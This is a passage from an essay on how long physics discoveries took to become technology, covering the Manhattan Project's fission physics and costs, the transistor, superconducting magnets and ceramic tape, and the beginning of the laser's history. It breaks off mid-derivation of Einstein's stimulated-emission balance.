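Bohr brought the news to New York on 16 January 1939. Herbert Anderson, a graduate student at Columbia University, had just built a detector and amplifier for a different experiment. He put a layer of uranium in the detector and took it to the university's cyclotron, a particle accelerator, but the cyclotron was working badly. He and a colleague used the colleague's small radium-beryllium neutron source instead, and saw fission on an oscilloscope that evening. Physicists at a conference in Washington telephoned their laboratories, and confirmations soon came from almost every major nuclear laboratory in the country.

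### Chain reactions and the number k

A fission also releases two or three neutrons. Some of them escape from the uranium, and other nuclei absorb some without splitting. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another fission. If a chain reaction starts with N₀ fissions, the number after g generations is

N = N₀ × kᵍ

The table shows what happens to a reaction that starts with 1,000 fissions.

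| k | After 10 generations | After 50 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 349 | 5 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | 2,594 | about 117,000 |
| 2 | 1,024,000 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |

The reaction dies out when k is below 1. Reactor operators keep k at 1 for steady power and let it rise very slightly above 1 to increase power.

A bomb needs a much higher value. A kilogram of uranium contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms, and a chain reaction that starts with one fission and doubles at each step would split them all in about 80 generations. Half of the fissions happen in the last generation and 99.9 percent in the last ten. The uranium therefore has to stay together until the end, because a bomb that blows itself apart earlier releases hardly any of its energy.

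### The calculation that changed minds

In 1939 the makeup of natural uranium seemed to rule out a bomb. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. About 99.3 percent is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting, and only 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which splits easily. A moderator, such as graphite, slows neutrons down, which makes them much more likely to split uranium-235. But a slow neutron takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to reach its next uranium nucleus. A bomb that relied on slow neutrons would burst its container in about that time and do little more damage than ordinary explosives.

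Around February 1940 Frisch, by then in England, asked the physicist Rudolf Peierls what would happen in a large piece of pure uranium-235. Peierls had published a theory of such reactions the previous autumn. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* explains that he had put no numbers into the formulae because physicists knew the necessary quantities only roughly. Frisch and Peierls (1940) supplied the numbers in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*.

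They calculated the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. Fission produces neutrons throughout a sphere of uranium, but neutrons escape only through its surface. Volume grows with the cube of the radius and surface area with the square, so a larger sphere loses a smaller share of its neutrons. At the critical radius k is exactly 1. Frisch and Peierls found that this radius is 0.8 times the mean free path, the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. They estimated the mean free path at 2.6 centimetres, which gives a radius of 2.1 centimetres. With a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, the critical mass is

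(4/3)π × 2.1³ × 15 ≈ 600 grams

They suggested a bomb of about one kilogram. In his letter to President Franklin Roosevelt the previous August, Einstein had described a bomb that a ship would carry into a port. The reaction would also be fast enough, because pure uranium-235 needs no moderator. A fast neutron would cause its next fission within 2.6 billionths of a second, so 80 generations of fission would take about a fifth of a millionth of a second.

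The 600-gram estimate was far too low. The critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 is about 50 kilograms. Nobody had measured how often fast neutrons split uranium-235, so Frisch and Peierls assumed that almost every collision did. The result is very sensitive to such assumptions, because doubling the mean free path doubles the critical radius and multiplies the critical mass by eight. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) still judges the analysis fundamentally sound, and Frisch and Peierls were right about the conclusion that mattered, that an aircraft could carry a bomb.

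The Bodleian Libraries' *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, 1940, 1978-1995* notes that the memorandum helped bring about the MAUD Committee, which studied the bomb for the British government. The committee's report of July 1941 estimated that the critical mass was ten kilograms and that a bomb would take about two years to build. American reviewers had been far less encouraging. One panel had discussed a bomb only in terms of slow neutrons, and on 11 July another could not promise any immediate applications. Vannevar Bush, who was running American war research, received a draft of the British report days later and took its findings to Roosevelt in October.

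Theory clearly shortened the lag in this case. Frisch and Peierls were much less reliable about manufacturing. They thought thermal diffusion, which separates isotopes between a hot and a cold surface, was simple enough to use on a large scale, and estimated that 100,000 tubes would yield 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. But separating uranium isotopes became the most expensive part of the American project.

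### Paying for every route at once

Funding came slowly at first. When Szilard asked Union Carbide to lend about $2,000 worth of graphite for an experiment, its research director was reluctant to gamble with stockholders' money. An Army officer told Szilard's group that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good. The U.S. government's first payment, in February 1940, was $6,000.

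By 1942 the United States was at war and Bush's advisers had several ways to make a nuclear explosive. They could separate uranium-235 from the uranium-238 in natural uranium, which is difficult because the two isotopes are chemically identical and differ in mass by only about 1 percent. Or they could make plutonium, a new element that forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Chemists can separate plutonium from uranium because it is a different element.

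In May 1942 the advisers could not tell which method would work best, so they recommended a crash programme to pursue all four then under study. The Army took over construction that summer, and General Leslie Groves soon took charge of what became the Manhattan Project. Groves told scientists that a wrong decision was better than none, and that they should pursue several designs if no single one stood out. The costs in the table run to the end of 1945 and come from *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013).

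| Route | Method | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation | A magnet bends the path of lighter atoms more sharply | Made the final bomb-grade uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee | $478 million |
| Gaseous diffusion | Lighter molecules pass more readily through a porous barrier | Supplied partly enriched uranium after long trouble with the barrier | $512 million |
| Thermal diffusion | The lighter isotope collects near a hot wall | Joined the project in 1944 and supplied slightly enriched uranium | $16 million |
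| Centrifuge | Spinning pushes the heavier isotope outwards | Groves's committee cancelled it in November 1942 after repeated breakdowns | Not listed |
| Plutonium | A reactor makes it and chemists extract it | Supplied the Trinity test from Hanford, Washington | $390 million |

The extra routes had begun as insurance, but none of the three uranium plants worked well enough alone. Groves's staff ended up running them in combination, with the diffusion plants partly enriching the uranium and the electromagnetic plant finishing the enrichment.

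Gosling puts total spending on the Manhattan Project at about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, while Wellerstein's itemised figures add up to $1.9 billion. The workforce peaked at 130,000, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work*. About 80 percent of the money went on the plants that made uranium-235 and plutonium. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bombs, received 4 percent.

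### What made it fast

One cause of this speed was the size of the effect. Marconi had needed better detectors to make use of faint radio waves, but a chain reaction amplifies itself, and a single stray neutron can start one. The bomb's designers mainly had to collect enough of the right material and bring it together quickly. But that material was hard to produce, and plutonium chemists had to scale up their laboratory process about a billionfold.

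Existing instruments sped up the early research. Besides Anderson's detector, physicists already had cyclotrons, built to study nuclei. Chemists at Berkeley used samples from one to identify plutonium in February 1941, almost two years before any reactor ran. Ernest Lawrence, who directed the laboratory there, converted another into a prototype for the electromagnetic plant. However, these instruments did little to speed up the factories.

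Existing industry mattered more at that stage. The chemical company DuPont built the Hanford works, and General Electric and Westinghouse supplied electrical equipment for Oak Ridge. When copper ran short, the Treasury lent almost 15,000 tons of silver for the magnet windings. Gosling writes that Oak Ridge used a seventh of the nation's electricity, but Wellerstein, citing generation records, puts the figure nearer 0.9 percent. Even the smaller share was a huge load that no country could have supplied in the 1880s. The lag for fission was therefore shorter because decades of developing electric power had already produced the necessary power stations, motors and manufacturers.

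The last cause was a government willing to pay for all this before anyone knew it would work. The United States, Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union all had access to the same physics, and their different results suggest that this willingness was decisive. German scientists discovered fission, and Germany had a strong chemical industry, but its government never committed to industrial production and was little nearer a bomb in 1945 than in 1939. Britain had the crucial calculation but could not spare the resources. The Soviet Union, even with the help of a spy at Los Alamos, did not test its first bomb until 1949, more than ten years after the discovery.

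### The steps that money could not skip

A crash programme can start one step before the previous step is finished. On 1 December 1942, Groves told DuPont to begin designing and building the plutonium works, the day before Fermi's reactor in Chicago showed that a chain reaction was possible. The reactor contained 400 tons of graphite and more than 50 tons of uranium and uranium oxide, and it first ran at half a watt.

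Groves also skipped most of the pilot plants, the small trial versions that engineers normally build before a factory, but this saved less time than he had hoped. At the electromagnetic plant in late 1943, vacuum tanks leaked, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnet coils. Groves shut down the first production unit in December, and the first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

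Some plutonium work had to happen in a fixed order. A pilot reactor at Oak Ridge started up in November 1943, and samples of its plutonium reached Los Alamos the next spring. Tests that summer confirmed that reactor-made plutonium contains a second isotope, plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and gives off neutrons. Los Alamos had planned to use a gun to fire one piece of plutonium into another, but those neutrons would have started the chain reaction too early and melted the pieces before they met. In July 1944 the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun and turned to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides.

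Implosion works because compression shortens the mean free path. The critical radius is inversely proportional to density, so for a sphere

critical mass ∝ 1/density²

and doubling the density cuts the critical mass to a quarter. Theorists could work this out on paper, but they could not learn how much plutonium-240 a reactor would produce until one had been running for months.

The first large reactor at Hanford unexpectedly began to lose power on 27 September 1944, after about three hours at high power, and by the next evening it had stopped. Xenon-135, a fission product, was absorbing too many neutrons for the chain reaction to continue. DuPont's engineers had installed many spare fuel tubes, which some scientists had criticised as excessive caution, and filling them with uranium was enough to overcome the effect of the xenon. Without those tubes, Hanford might well not have produced plutonium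 for a bomb before the war ended.

Even a working reactor needs time to make plutonium. Hanford's workers removed the first batch of irradiated uranium on Christmas Day, stored it for several weeks to let the most intense radioactivity decay, and then extracted the plutonium. Los Alamos received its first delivery on 2 February 1945 and larger amounts from May. The laboratory detonated the implosion bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July, in the Trinity test. The United States dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima three weeks later without a full test, because the laboratory was confident in its simpler gun design.

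### Electricity took longer

After the war, engineers who wanted to generate electricity already had working reactors, trained staff and a uranium supply. It still took them until 1951 to light bulbs with power from Experimental Breeder Reactor I, until 1954 to supply a public grid from Obninsk, and until 1956 to open Calder Hall, which also made plutonium for British weapons.

A shortage of research money does not explain the slower pace. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a comparison by the Congressional Research Service, notes that people generally regard the American energy programmes of the 1970s as less successful than the bomb or the Moon landings. Another of the service's reports puts federal spending on nuclear energy research, including fusion, at about $51.6 billion in 2016 prices between 1948 and 1977. The bomb cost much less,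 roughly $30 billion in 2012 prices.

Cost and safety were harder problems for a power station than for a weapon. The gun in the uranium bomb could have a light barrel because it would fire only once, but a power reactor has to run for years and compete with coal. The Hanford reactors generated no electricity, and each was designed to use 75,000 gallons of water a minute to carry away the heat. Their builders dealt with much of the danger by choosing an isolated site of nearly half a million acres. A utility that wants to build near a city has to get permission, but Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago project, let Fermi build the first reactor under a university sports stand without asking the university's president, because the president would have had to refuse.

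### Precedent or outlier

The best argument for treating the bomb as a precedent is that eminent physicists misjudged it until very late. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells how Fermi dismissed a chain reaction as a "remote possibility", by which he meant 10 percent, even after the discovery of fission. He had one running less than four years later. A short calculation then helped persuade governments to act, and an industrial state compressed the engineering into a few years. A rich government that feared a rival could presumably do something similar today.

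*We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) argues that the Manhattan Project was an outlier. Fear of a German bomb drove the work, and secrecy protected it from scrutiny. Vannevar Bush estimated the cost at $400 million in 1942, and it grew fivefold while officials kept most of Congress uninformed. The bomb also had only one customer. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* reports an argument from the journal *Research Policy* that changing the energy supply depends on large numbers of firms and individuals adopting a range of new technologies, which neither the Manhattan Project nor Apollo did.

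The argument that the bomb is an outlier is stronger for most technologies, because a product usually has to be cheap, safe and durable before many people will buy it. The bomb is a better guide to devices that a single government wants urgently at almost any price, provided that the effect is large and existing industry can make the materials. Even then, theory accounted for only part of the lag, since four of the six and a half years came after the MAUD report had set out the basic case for the bomb.

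## Transistors and superconducting magnets: waiting for materials

By 1942 the scientists of the Manhattan Project knew which two substances would make a bomb, and with enough money and factories they could produce them. By contrast, physicists had observed the basic effects behind transistors and superconducting magnets, and had even proposed the devices, decades before anybody could make a suitable material. A transistor needs a crystal far purer than any industry produced before the Second World War. A superconducting magnet needs a wire that carries a large current without resistance in a strong magnetic field, and for almost fifty years after the discovery of superconductivity nobody knew of a substance that could do this.

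### Bands, holes and impurities

A transistor is a small solid device in which a weak signal controls a stronger current, as de Forest's audion did with a hot filament in a vacuum. It is made of a semiconductor, such as germanium or silicon, which conducts electricity better than glass but much worse than copper. According to *The Link Between Science and Invention* (Nelson, 1962), experimenters knew two strange facts about semiconductors by 1900. They conduct better when warm, whereas metals conduct worse. Semiconductors also sometimes pass current more easily in one direction than in the other. Radio operators used this second effect in their crystal detectors without knowing why it occurred.

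The explanation came from quantum mechanics, the theory of matter on the atomic scale that Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger set out in 1925 and 1926. In this theory an electron behaves partly like a wave, and when bound to an atom it can have only certain energies. Felix Bloch applied the theory to crystals in 1928. He found that an electron wave can travel through a perfectly regular crystal without losing strength, so resistance comes from irregularities such as foreign atoms and the vibration of the crystal. When atoms join in a crystal, their separate energy levels spread into continuous ranges called bands, with gaps between them that no electron can occupy.

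In 1931 Alan Wilson, a Cambridge physicist working in Leipzig, used bands to explain semiconductors. The electrons in a completely full band carry no net current, because their motions cancel. Metals conduct because they have a partly filled band. In an insulator the highest occupied band is full, and a wide gap separates it from the empty band above. A semiconductor has the same arrangement but a narrower gap, so heat lifts a few electrons into the upper band, where they can move freely. Their number depends mainly on

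e^(−E/2kT)

where E is the width of the gap, T is the temperature and k is a constant that converts temperature into energy. At room temperature kT is about 0.025 electronvolts. The gap is 0.67 electronvolts in germanium and 1.1 in silicon, and this modest difference gives pure germanium thousands of times as many free electrons as pure silicon.

Each electron that crosses the gap leaves behind a hole, an empty place that neighbouring electrons can fill. As they fill it, the hole moves and behaves like a particle with a positive charge. Doping, which means adding small amounts of another element, changes the balance between electrons and holes. A germanium atom has four outer electrons and uses all of them to bond with its neighbours. An arsenic atom has five, so one is left over to carry current, and the crystal becomes n-type (for negative). A gallium atom has three, which leaves a hole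 and makes the crystal p-type (for positive).

Very little doping is enough to change how germanium conducts. At room temperature, heat frees about one electron for every two billion atoms in pure germanium. If one atom in 100 million is arsenic, the arsenic supplies nearly twenty times as many free electrons as the germanium. A chemist in the 1930s would have called that crystal extraordinarily pure, yet stray atoms would still have determined its electrical behavior. The physicist Wolfgang Pauli had some reason to call semiconductors "a filthy mess" in 1931, as quoted in the Computer History Museum's *1931*.

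### An amplifier on paper

The physicist Julius Lilienfeld had already filed an American patent in 1926 for a copper sulfide amplifier of the type now called a field-effect transistor. In this design, a metal plate lies close to a thin slab of semiconductor without touching it. A voltage on the plate draws charge into the slab, which should change how well the slab conducts, so a small signal on the plate would control a larger current through the slab. Oskar Heil, a German engineer, patented a similar idea in the mid-1930s. No record shows that either man built a working device, according to the Computer History Museum's *1926*.

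Other physicists hoped to copy the audion by putting a wire grid, like its third electrode, inside a crystal rectifier (a crystal that passes current one way). But the rectifying layer in such a crystal is only about a ten-thousandth of a centimetre thick, far too thin to hold a grid. Rudolf Hilsch and Robert Pohl solved this problem in 1938 by using potassium bromide, in which the layer is about a centimetre thick. Their crystal amplified only signals that changed about once a second or more slowly, so it could not amplify speech, which varies hundreds or thousands of times a second.

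Poor materials held back the theory as well. In his Nobel lecture, *Semiconductor research leading to the point contact transistor*, Bardeen (1956) recalled that most experiments of the 1930s used copper oxide and selenium, which have complicated structures and are hard to control. When measurements disagreed with calculations, physicists could not tell whether the theory was incomplete or the sample was bad. Wilson's 1932 explanation of rectification turned out to be wrong, and satisfactory ones appeared only in 1938.

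### What radar supplied

Valves had largely replaced crystal detectors in the 1920s, partly because engineers understood valves better and could see how to improve them. Crystals came back when radio engineers moved to higher frequencies, where ordinary valves worked badly. Metallurgists at Bell Telephone Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, learned to purify silicon and add measured amounts of other elements. Arsenic and phosphorus gave one kind of rectifier, and boron and aluminium gave the opposite kind. The metallurgists named the two types n and p before anyone had a theory to explain the difference.

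The war then created an urgent demand for crystal rectifiers, which radar sets needed to handle their very short radio waves, so the American government paid for large programmes on germanium at Purdue University and on silicon at Bell Labs. Frederick Seitz, a physicist who later wrote a history of this work, credits it with completely changing attitudes to the two elements, which physicists had treated as exotic. Neither programme was trying to make an amplifier, but by 1946 their staff could produce fairly pure germanium and silicon and set their electrical properties by doping, which nobody had been able to do when Wilson published his theory.

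Bell Labs set up a semiconductor group at the start of 1946 under the physicist William Shockley. The group belonged to a solid-state department that spent about half a million dollars a year. Nelson estimates that around thirteen people played a major part in the work that led to the transistor. The group chose to study germanium and silicon because they form simple crystals, so it could finally compare theory and experiment closely.

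### Why the field effect failed

Shockley calculated that a field-effect amplifier should work with the new materials. When colleagues tested the idea on thin films of germanium and silicon, the effect was about a thousandth of the predicted size, and the current sometimes changed in the wrong direction.

John Bardeen, the group's theorist, proposed that electrons were getting stuck at the surface. Atoms at the surface of a silicon crystal lack neighbours on one side, which leaves unused bonds that can trap electrons. Physicists call these traps surface states. Trapped electrons cannot carry current, and together they cancel most of the metal plate's field before it reaches the interior of the crystal.

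A rough calculation shows how few traps it takes. The number of electrons that a field E draws to each unit of surface is

n = ε₀E/e

where ε₀ is the electric constant and e is the charge of one electron. Air breaks down in a field of about 3 million volts per metre, and a field of that strength draws in only about 17 billion electrons per square centimetre. A silicon surface has about 700 trillion atoms in the same area. If one surface atom in 40,000 held a trap, the traps could absorb the entire charge. Purifying the interior of the crystal would not have helped, and Lilienfeld could not have solved the problem with the methods of 1926.

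### Two transistors in three years

To test this explanation, Bardeen and the experimenter Walter Brattain spent much of 1947 probing germanium surfaces with metal contacts. On 16 December Brattain pressed two strips of gold foil, a few hundredths of a millimetre apart, onto a germanium crystal. A small current through one strip produced a large change in the current through the other. In this device, the point-contact transistor, the first contact injected holes into n-type germanium and the second collected them, so it did not use the field effect. The germanium was the same grade that manufacturers used for high-voltage diodes, with about one impurity atom in 100 million.

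The holes were minority carriers, meaning that electrons greatly outnumber them in n-type material. Wilson's 1931 model implied that both kinds of carrier are always present, but Nelson found that almost everyone had ignored the rarer kind. Once the experiment drew attention to minority carriers, Shockley designed a better device in about a month.

Shockley's junction transistor has two n-type layers around a thin p-type layer, or the reverse. A small voltage between the first layer and the middle one releases electrons into the middle. If that layer is thin enough, most of them cross it before they meet a hole, and the third layer collects them. A small change in the first circuit therefore controls nearly all the current in the second, which can run at a much higher voltage. Nelson writes of this device that "essentially the theory was the invention".

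Shockley had the design by late January 1948, but no suitable crystal to make it from. Ordinary germanium was a mass of small crystals, and the boundaries between them interfered with the carriers. Gordon Teal and John Little first had to grow single crystals by slowly pulling a small seed out of molten germanium. Teal and Morgan Sparks then learned to change the doping while the crystal grew, and in April 1950 they and Shockley produced a crystal with a thin p-type layer inside n-type material. Making the material for a correct design took more than two years, even in a laboratory with some of the world's best crystal growers.

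### From purer germanium to silicon

The next large gain in purity came from zone refining, which William Pfann developed at Bell Labs in 1950 and 1951. A heater moves along a bar of germanium, melting a short section at a time. Most impurities dissolve more readily in the liquid than in the solid, so the germanium that freezes behind the heater is purer, and the molten section carries the impurities towards the end of the bar. Repeating the process purifies the bar further, and the operator cuts off the dirty end. The Computer History Museum's *1951* reports a best result of one impurity in ten billion atoms, which it compares to a pinch of salt in three freight cars of sugar. At that purity, heat frees more electrons in germanium than the impurities do.

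Engineers had always expected silicon to work better than germanium, because its wider band gap leaves fewer stray carriers at room temperature. But silicon melts at 1,415°C, compared with 937°C for germanium, and when molten it reacts with the quartz containers that germanium growers used. Henry Theuerer solved this by standing the silicon rod upright and melting a narrow band in the middle, which surface tension held in place without a container. By early 1955 he had silicon with less than one impurity per billion atoms. Teal, who had moved to Texas Instruments, had made the first silicon transistor the year before.

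The field-effect design returned in 1959, when John Atalla and Dawon Kahng at Bell Labs found that a layer of silicon dioxide, grown with heat on a very clean silicon surface, removed most of the surface states. The oxide bonds to the surface atoms that would otherwise trap electrons, and it also insulates the silicon from the metal plate. The missing material was a clean boundary between two common substances. Atalla and Kahng had a working transistor by 1960. The Computer History Museum's *1960* notes that Bell Labs did not pursue it, because it was slow and the telephone system had no pressing need for it. Other companies put versions on sale in 1964, 38 years after Lilienfeld's patent, and over 99 percent of microchips now use this type of transistor.

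### How much was theory?

Ross (1997), in *The Foundation of the Silicon Age*, describes semiconductor work before 1946 as "much art and much tinkering" with almost no science. This slightly undersells Wilson's work, but it fits the devices people were making. Ross, later president of Bell Labs, shows that empirical work stayed important after 1947. Early transistors failed in damp air, so engineers sealed them in metal cases and baked them by trial and error until failures became very rare. A full solution took almost 20 years. According to Nelson, Bell Labs spent more on making the transistor reliable and cheap than on the research that produced it.

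In *Three Common Misconceptions About the Nature and Nurture of Research*, Narayanamurti and Tsao (2022) reject the idea that science sets the pace for technology. They point out that the transistor was invented at virtually the same time as the effect behind it was discovered, and that early explanations helped engineers design new transistors even when they were wrong. This describes 1947 and 1948 well, when a failed device led to a theory of surfaces, tests of that theory produced a different device, and the explanation of that device led to a third.

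It is less convincing for the longer period. Tinkering probably wouldn't have produced the junction transistor, because the design depends on carriers that no one could see. The Bell group also used theory to decide which crystals to study and to explain why the field effect had failed. A sharper theorist might have designed the junction transistor in the 1930s, since Yakov Frenkel had by then published equations that covered both kinds of carrier. But the design would probably have stayed on paper until the late 1940s, because no one could have grown the crystal it needed.

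Hearing-aid makers began selling models with transistors at the end of 1952, 21 years after Wilson's theory. Customers accepted the high price because the new devices were small and ran on little power. Vacuum valves still outsold transistors by about two to one in dollars when Nelson was writing.

### Why the first superconductors made poor magnets

Superconductivity is the complete loss of electrical resistance in some materials at very low temperatures. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered it in Leiden in 1911, when he cooled mercury with liquid helium to about 4 degrees above absolute zero. By 1913 he had proposed a superconducting magnet coil, which would need no power to maintain its field. But when he sent a current through a coil of superconducting lead wire, the resistance returned in a field only a few times stronger than that of a refrigerator magnet, according to Symmetry's *Superconducting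 magnets*.

The reason became clearer in 1933, when Walther Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld found that a superconductor pushes magnetic fields out of its interior. This takes energy, and the amount for each cubic metre of metal is

B²/2μ₀

where B is the strength of the field and μ₀ is the magnetic constant. Becoming superconducting saves the metal a small, fixed amount of energy. When expelling the field costs more than that, the metal returns to its normal state. Lead reaches this limit at about 0.08 tesla, even close to absolute zero. Because the cost grows with the square of the field, expelling 8.8 tesla would take about 12,000 times as much energy.

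Some alloys need much less energy to stay superconducting in a magnetic field because the field passes through them in thin threads. Each thread has a core of normal metal, and the material between the threads stays superconducting. Alexei Abrikosov, in Moscow, published the theory of these threads in 1957. At 8.8 tesla they are about 16 nanometres apart. A current pushes the threads sideways, and if they move, they give off heat and the resistance returns. A useful wire therefore needs flaws, such as tiny grains or particles of another substance, to hold the threads still. Magnet makers had to learn to add the right flaws, unlike transistor makers, who spent years removing defects from their crystals.

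Experimenters had come close to this discovery much earlier. In 1930 Wander de Haas and Jacob Voogd found that an alloy of lead and bismuth stayed superconducting at about 2 tesla. Later tests showed it could carry only a small current in such fields, and interest faded. *RCA Review* (1964) describes superconductivity as largely an academic subject for nearly forty years after its discovery, and lists better helium refrigeration, from 1949, among the advances that changed that. Liquid helium had also been scarce for much of those forty years.

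### Niobium wire and the 1957 theory

George Yntema reported in January 1955 that he had produced a field of 0.71 tesla with a coil of niobium wire around an iron core. *Nb-Ti from beginnings to perfection* records that the wire was 0.05 millimetres thick and that the manufacturer had hardened it by cold drawing, which fills the metal with defects. Few people seem to have noticed his result, since Stanley Autler at MIT developed similar coils independently four years later.

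In the decisive test, on 15 December 1960, John Kunzler's group at Bell Labs put a rod of niobium–tin into the strongest field they had, 8.8 tesla. It was still superconducting, to the group's "complete surprise" (quoted in Tachikawa and Lee, *History of Nb3Sn and Related A15 Wires*). The group's early 1961 paper reported a current density of 100,000 amperes per square centimetre, according to *Niobium Titanium Workhorse Supermagnet Material* (2011). Copper house wiring safely carries roughly a hundredth of that.

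Researchers at Bell Labs discovered in 1954 that niobium–tin is a superconductor, while making about 30 compounds with the same crystal structure. Nobody tested it in a strong magnetic field until six years later.

It had also existed for three years before the first successful microscopic theory of superconductivity, one that explains the effect from the behaviour of individual electrons. Bardeen, by then at the University of Illinois, published it in 1957 with Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer. They showed that vibrations of the crystal can make electrons attract one another weakly and form pairs, and that the pairs then move together without resistance. In its simplest form the theory gives the temperature at which superconductivity begins as

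T = 1.13 θ e^(−1/λ)

where θ is a temperature that depends on how fast the atoms vibrate, and λ is the strength of the attraction. The exponential makes the formula a poor guide to new materials. Raising λ from 0.25 to 0.30 almost doubles T, and nobody in 1957 could calculate λ that accurately for a real compound. The formula also gives no information about flaws, which determine how much current a wire can carry in a strong field.

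The 1957 theory thus contributed little to the development of useful wire. Abrikosov's theory was much more relevant, but most Western physicists took it up only when they were trying to explain Kunzler's result. The 1957 theory did lead fairly quickly to other devices, including very sensitive magnetic detectors based on an effect that Brian Josephson predicted in 1962.

Niobium–tin is brittle, so manufacturers have to form it inside a wire that is already in shape. Alloys of niobium with zirconium or titanium are easier to draw into wire. By 1964 companies were selling niobium–zirconium magnets of up to 6 tesla (Kim, 1964, *Superconducting magnets and hard superconductivity*). Niobium–titanium later became the standard material, though researchers had at first thought it unpromising. Ted Berlincourt and Richard Hake first measured its high-field performance in April 1961, three months after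 the niobium–tin paper.

These early magnets mostly went to research laboratories. They could also fail suddenly, because a slight movement of the magnetic threads could heat the wire enough to destroy its superconductivity. In the 1960s engineers learned to embed many fine superconducting filaments in copper, which conducts the heat away and briefly carries the current if a filament stops superconducting.

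Hospitals became large customers for superconducting magnets after about 1980, when they began using magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). An MRI scanner lines up hydrogen nuclei in the body with a strong, steady field, disturbs them with radio waves and makes a picture from the signals they return. Paul Lauterbur published the imaging method only in 1973, and it needed computers to process the signals. So the last part of the lag from 1911 was spent waiting for a use, and better wire alone could not have ended it.

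### Ceramics that had to become tape

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found signs of superconductivity at about 30 degrees above absolute zero in a ceramic of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen. Within a year other groups had a ceramic containing yttrium that superconducted at 93 degrees, warm enough to be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 degrees and costs far less than helium. The 1957 theory had not led anyone to expect superconductivity at these temperatures. Narayanamurti (2022), in *Technoscientific Research*, cites these oxides as materials whose behaviour physicists could not have predicted from the constituent parts alone.

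Newspapers were soon predicting cheap power lines and floating trains, but ceramics break when bent like wire. A worse problem was that ordinary samples consist of many small crystals, or grains, which point in different directions. Experiments at IBM in the late 1980s showed that the maximum current between neighbouring grains falls roughly exponentially as the angle between them grows. At a typical rate of decline, a 12-degree mismatch cuts the current to about 5 percent of what aligned grains can carry. A good conductor a kilometre long therefore needs almost all its grains aligned to within a few degrees along its whole length.

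The first commercial approach used a related ceramic containing bismuth, whose flat grains line up fairly well when manufacturers pack the powder into silver tubes and roll them into tape. But silver is expensive, and at liquid-nitrogen temperature the tape loses much of its capacity to carry current in a magnetic field.

Yttrium tape took longer because manufacturers have to grow something close to a single crystal on a flexible metal strip. In one method, a beam of ions strikes a thin oxide layer at an angle while it forms on the strip, so that only grains with the right orientation grow well. In another, heavy rolling and heat align the grains of the metal itself. Further layers copy the alignment, and the last is the superconductor, often only one or two micrometres thick. Researchers had both methods working on short samples by the mid-1990s, but no manufacturer could make good tape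 in single pieces more than a kilometre long until the late 2000s.

In 2008, 22 years after the discovery of the first ceramic superconductor, a power cable in Albany, New York, included a 30-metre section of yttrium tape. Builders of experimental fusion reactors later became major buyers of the tape. Its makers had to control the angles of its grains over long distances, which they learned to do mostly by building and adjusting deposition machines. They did not need a theory of why the ceramics superconduct, and physicists still had not agreed on one when the tape went on sale.

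| Stage | Transistor | Niobium magnets | Yttrium ceramic tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed effect | One-way current in crystals, 1874 | Superconductivity, 1911 | Ceramic superconductors, 1986 |
| Theory | Quantum mechanics, 1925–26; band theory of semiconductors, 1931 | Microscopic theory and theory of magnetic threads, both 1957 | None agreed when tape went on sale |
| Suitable material | Doped germanium, 1940s; single crystals, 1948–50 | Niobium–tin, made in 1954 and tested in a high field in 1960 | Aligned layers on metal strip, 1990s |
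| Demonstration | Point-contact transistor, 1947 | Niobium coil, 1955 | Short tapes, 1990s |
| Usable technology | Hearing aids, 1952 | Hospital scanners, about 1980 | Section of a grid cable, 2008 |
| Wide use | 1960s | 1980s | Not yet |
| Lag to usable technology | 21 years from band theory | About 69 years from observation | 22 years from observation |
| Main causes of delay | Impure crystals; neglect of minority carriers | No known high-field wire; no large market before MRI | Brittleness; aligning grains over long distances |

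## The laser: known ingredients that nobody combined for decades

The transistor could not be built until pure crystals were available, and the superconducting magnet required a new kind of wire. A laser can be much simpler. *Quiet Lasers* (2009) explains that a helium–neon laser differs from an ordinary neon tube in having two mirrors that face each other from the ends of the tube. Neon tubes were lighting shop fronts in the 1920s, but the first laser of any kind did not work until May 1960, 44 years after Albert Einstein published the principle behind it. For about half of that time, hardly anybody was trying to build one, so the laser is probably the clearest case of idle time in modern physics.

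### Stimulated emission, inversion and feedback

The word laser stands for light amplification by stimulated emission of radiation. Einstein introduced stimulated emission in 1916 and again in a better-known paper of 1917. Natarajan (2013), in *Einstein as armchair detective*, retraces the argument, which starts from a gas of atoms in balance with light at a temperature T. Each atom has a lower and an upper energy state. In the simplest case, the numbers of atoms in the two states, N₁ and N₂, have the ratio

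N₂/N₁ = e^(−hν/kT)

where ν is the frequency of the light, h is Planck's constant and hν is the energy gap between the states.

Physicists already knew of two ways for an atom to change state. It can absorb light and move up, at a rate Bρ that grows with the intensity of the light, ρ. Or it can emit light spontaneously and drop down, at a fixed rate A. Einstein saw that these two processes cannot stay in balance in a very hot gas. As the temperature rises the light becomes more intense without limit, so absorption does too, but spontaneous emission cannot keep up because it does not depend on the light. He therefore added a third process, in which light makes an excited atom emit more light of the same frequency. The balance becomes

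N₁Bρ = N₂A + N₂Bρ

and solving it for ρ gives

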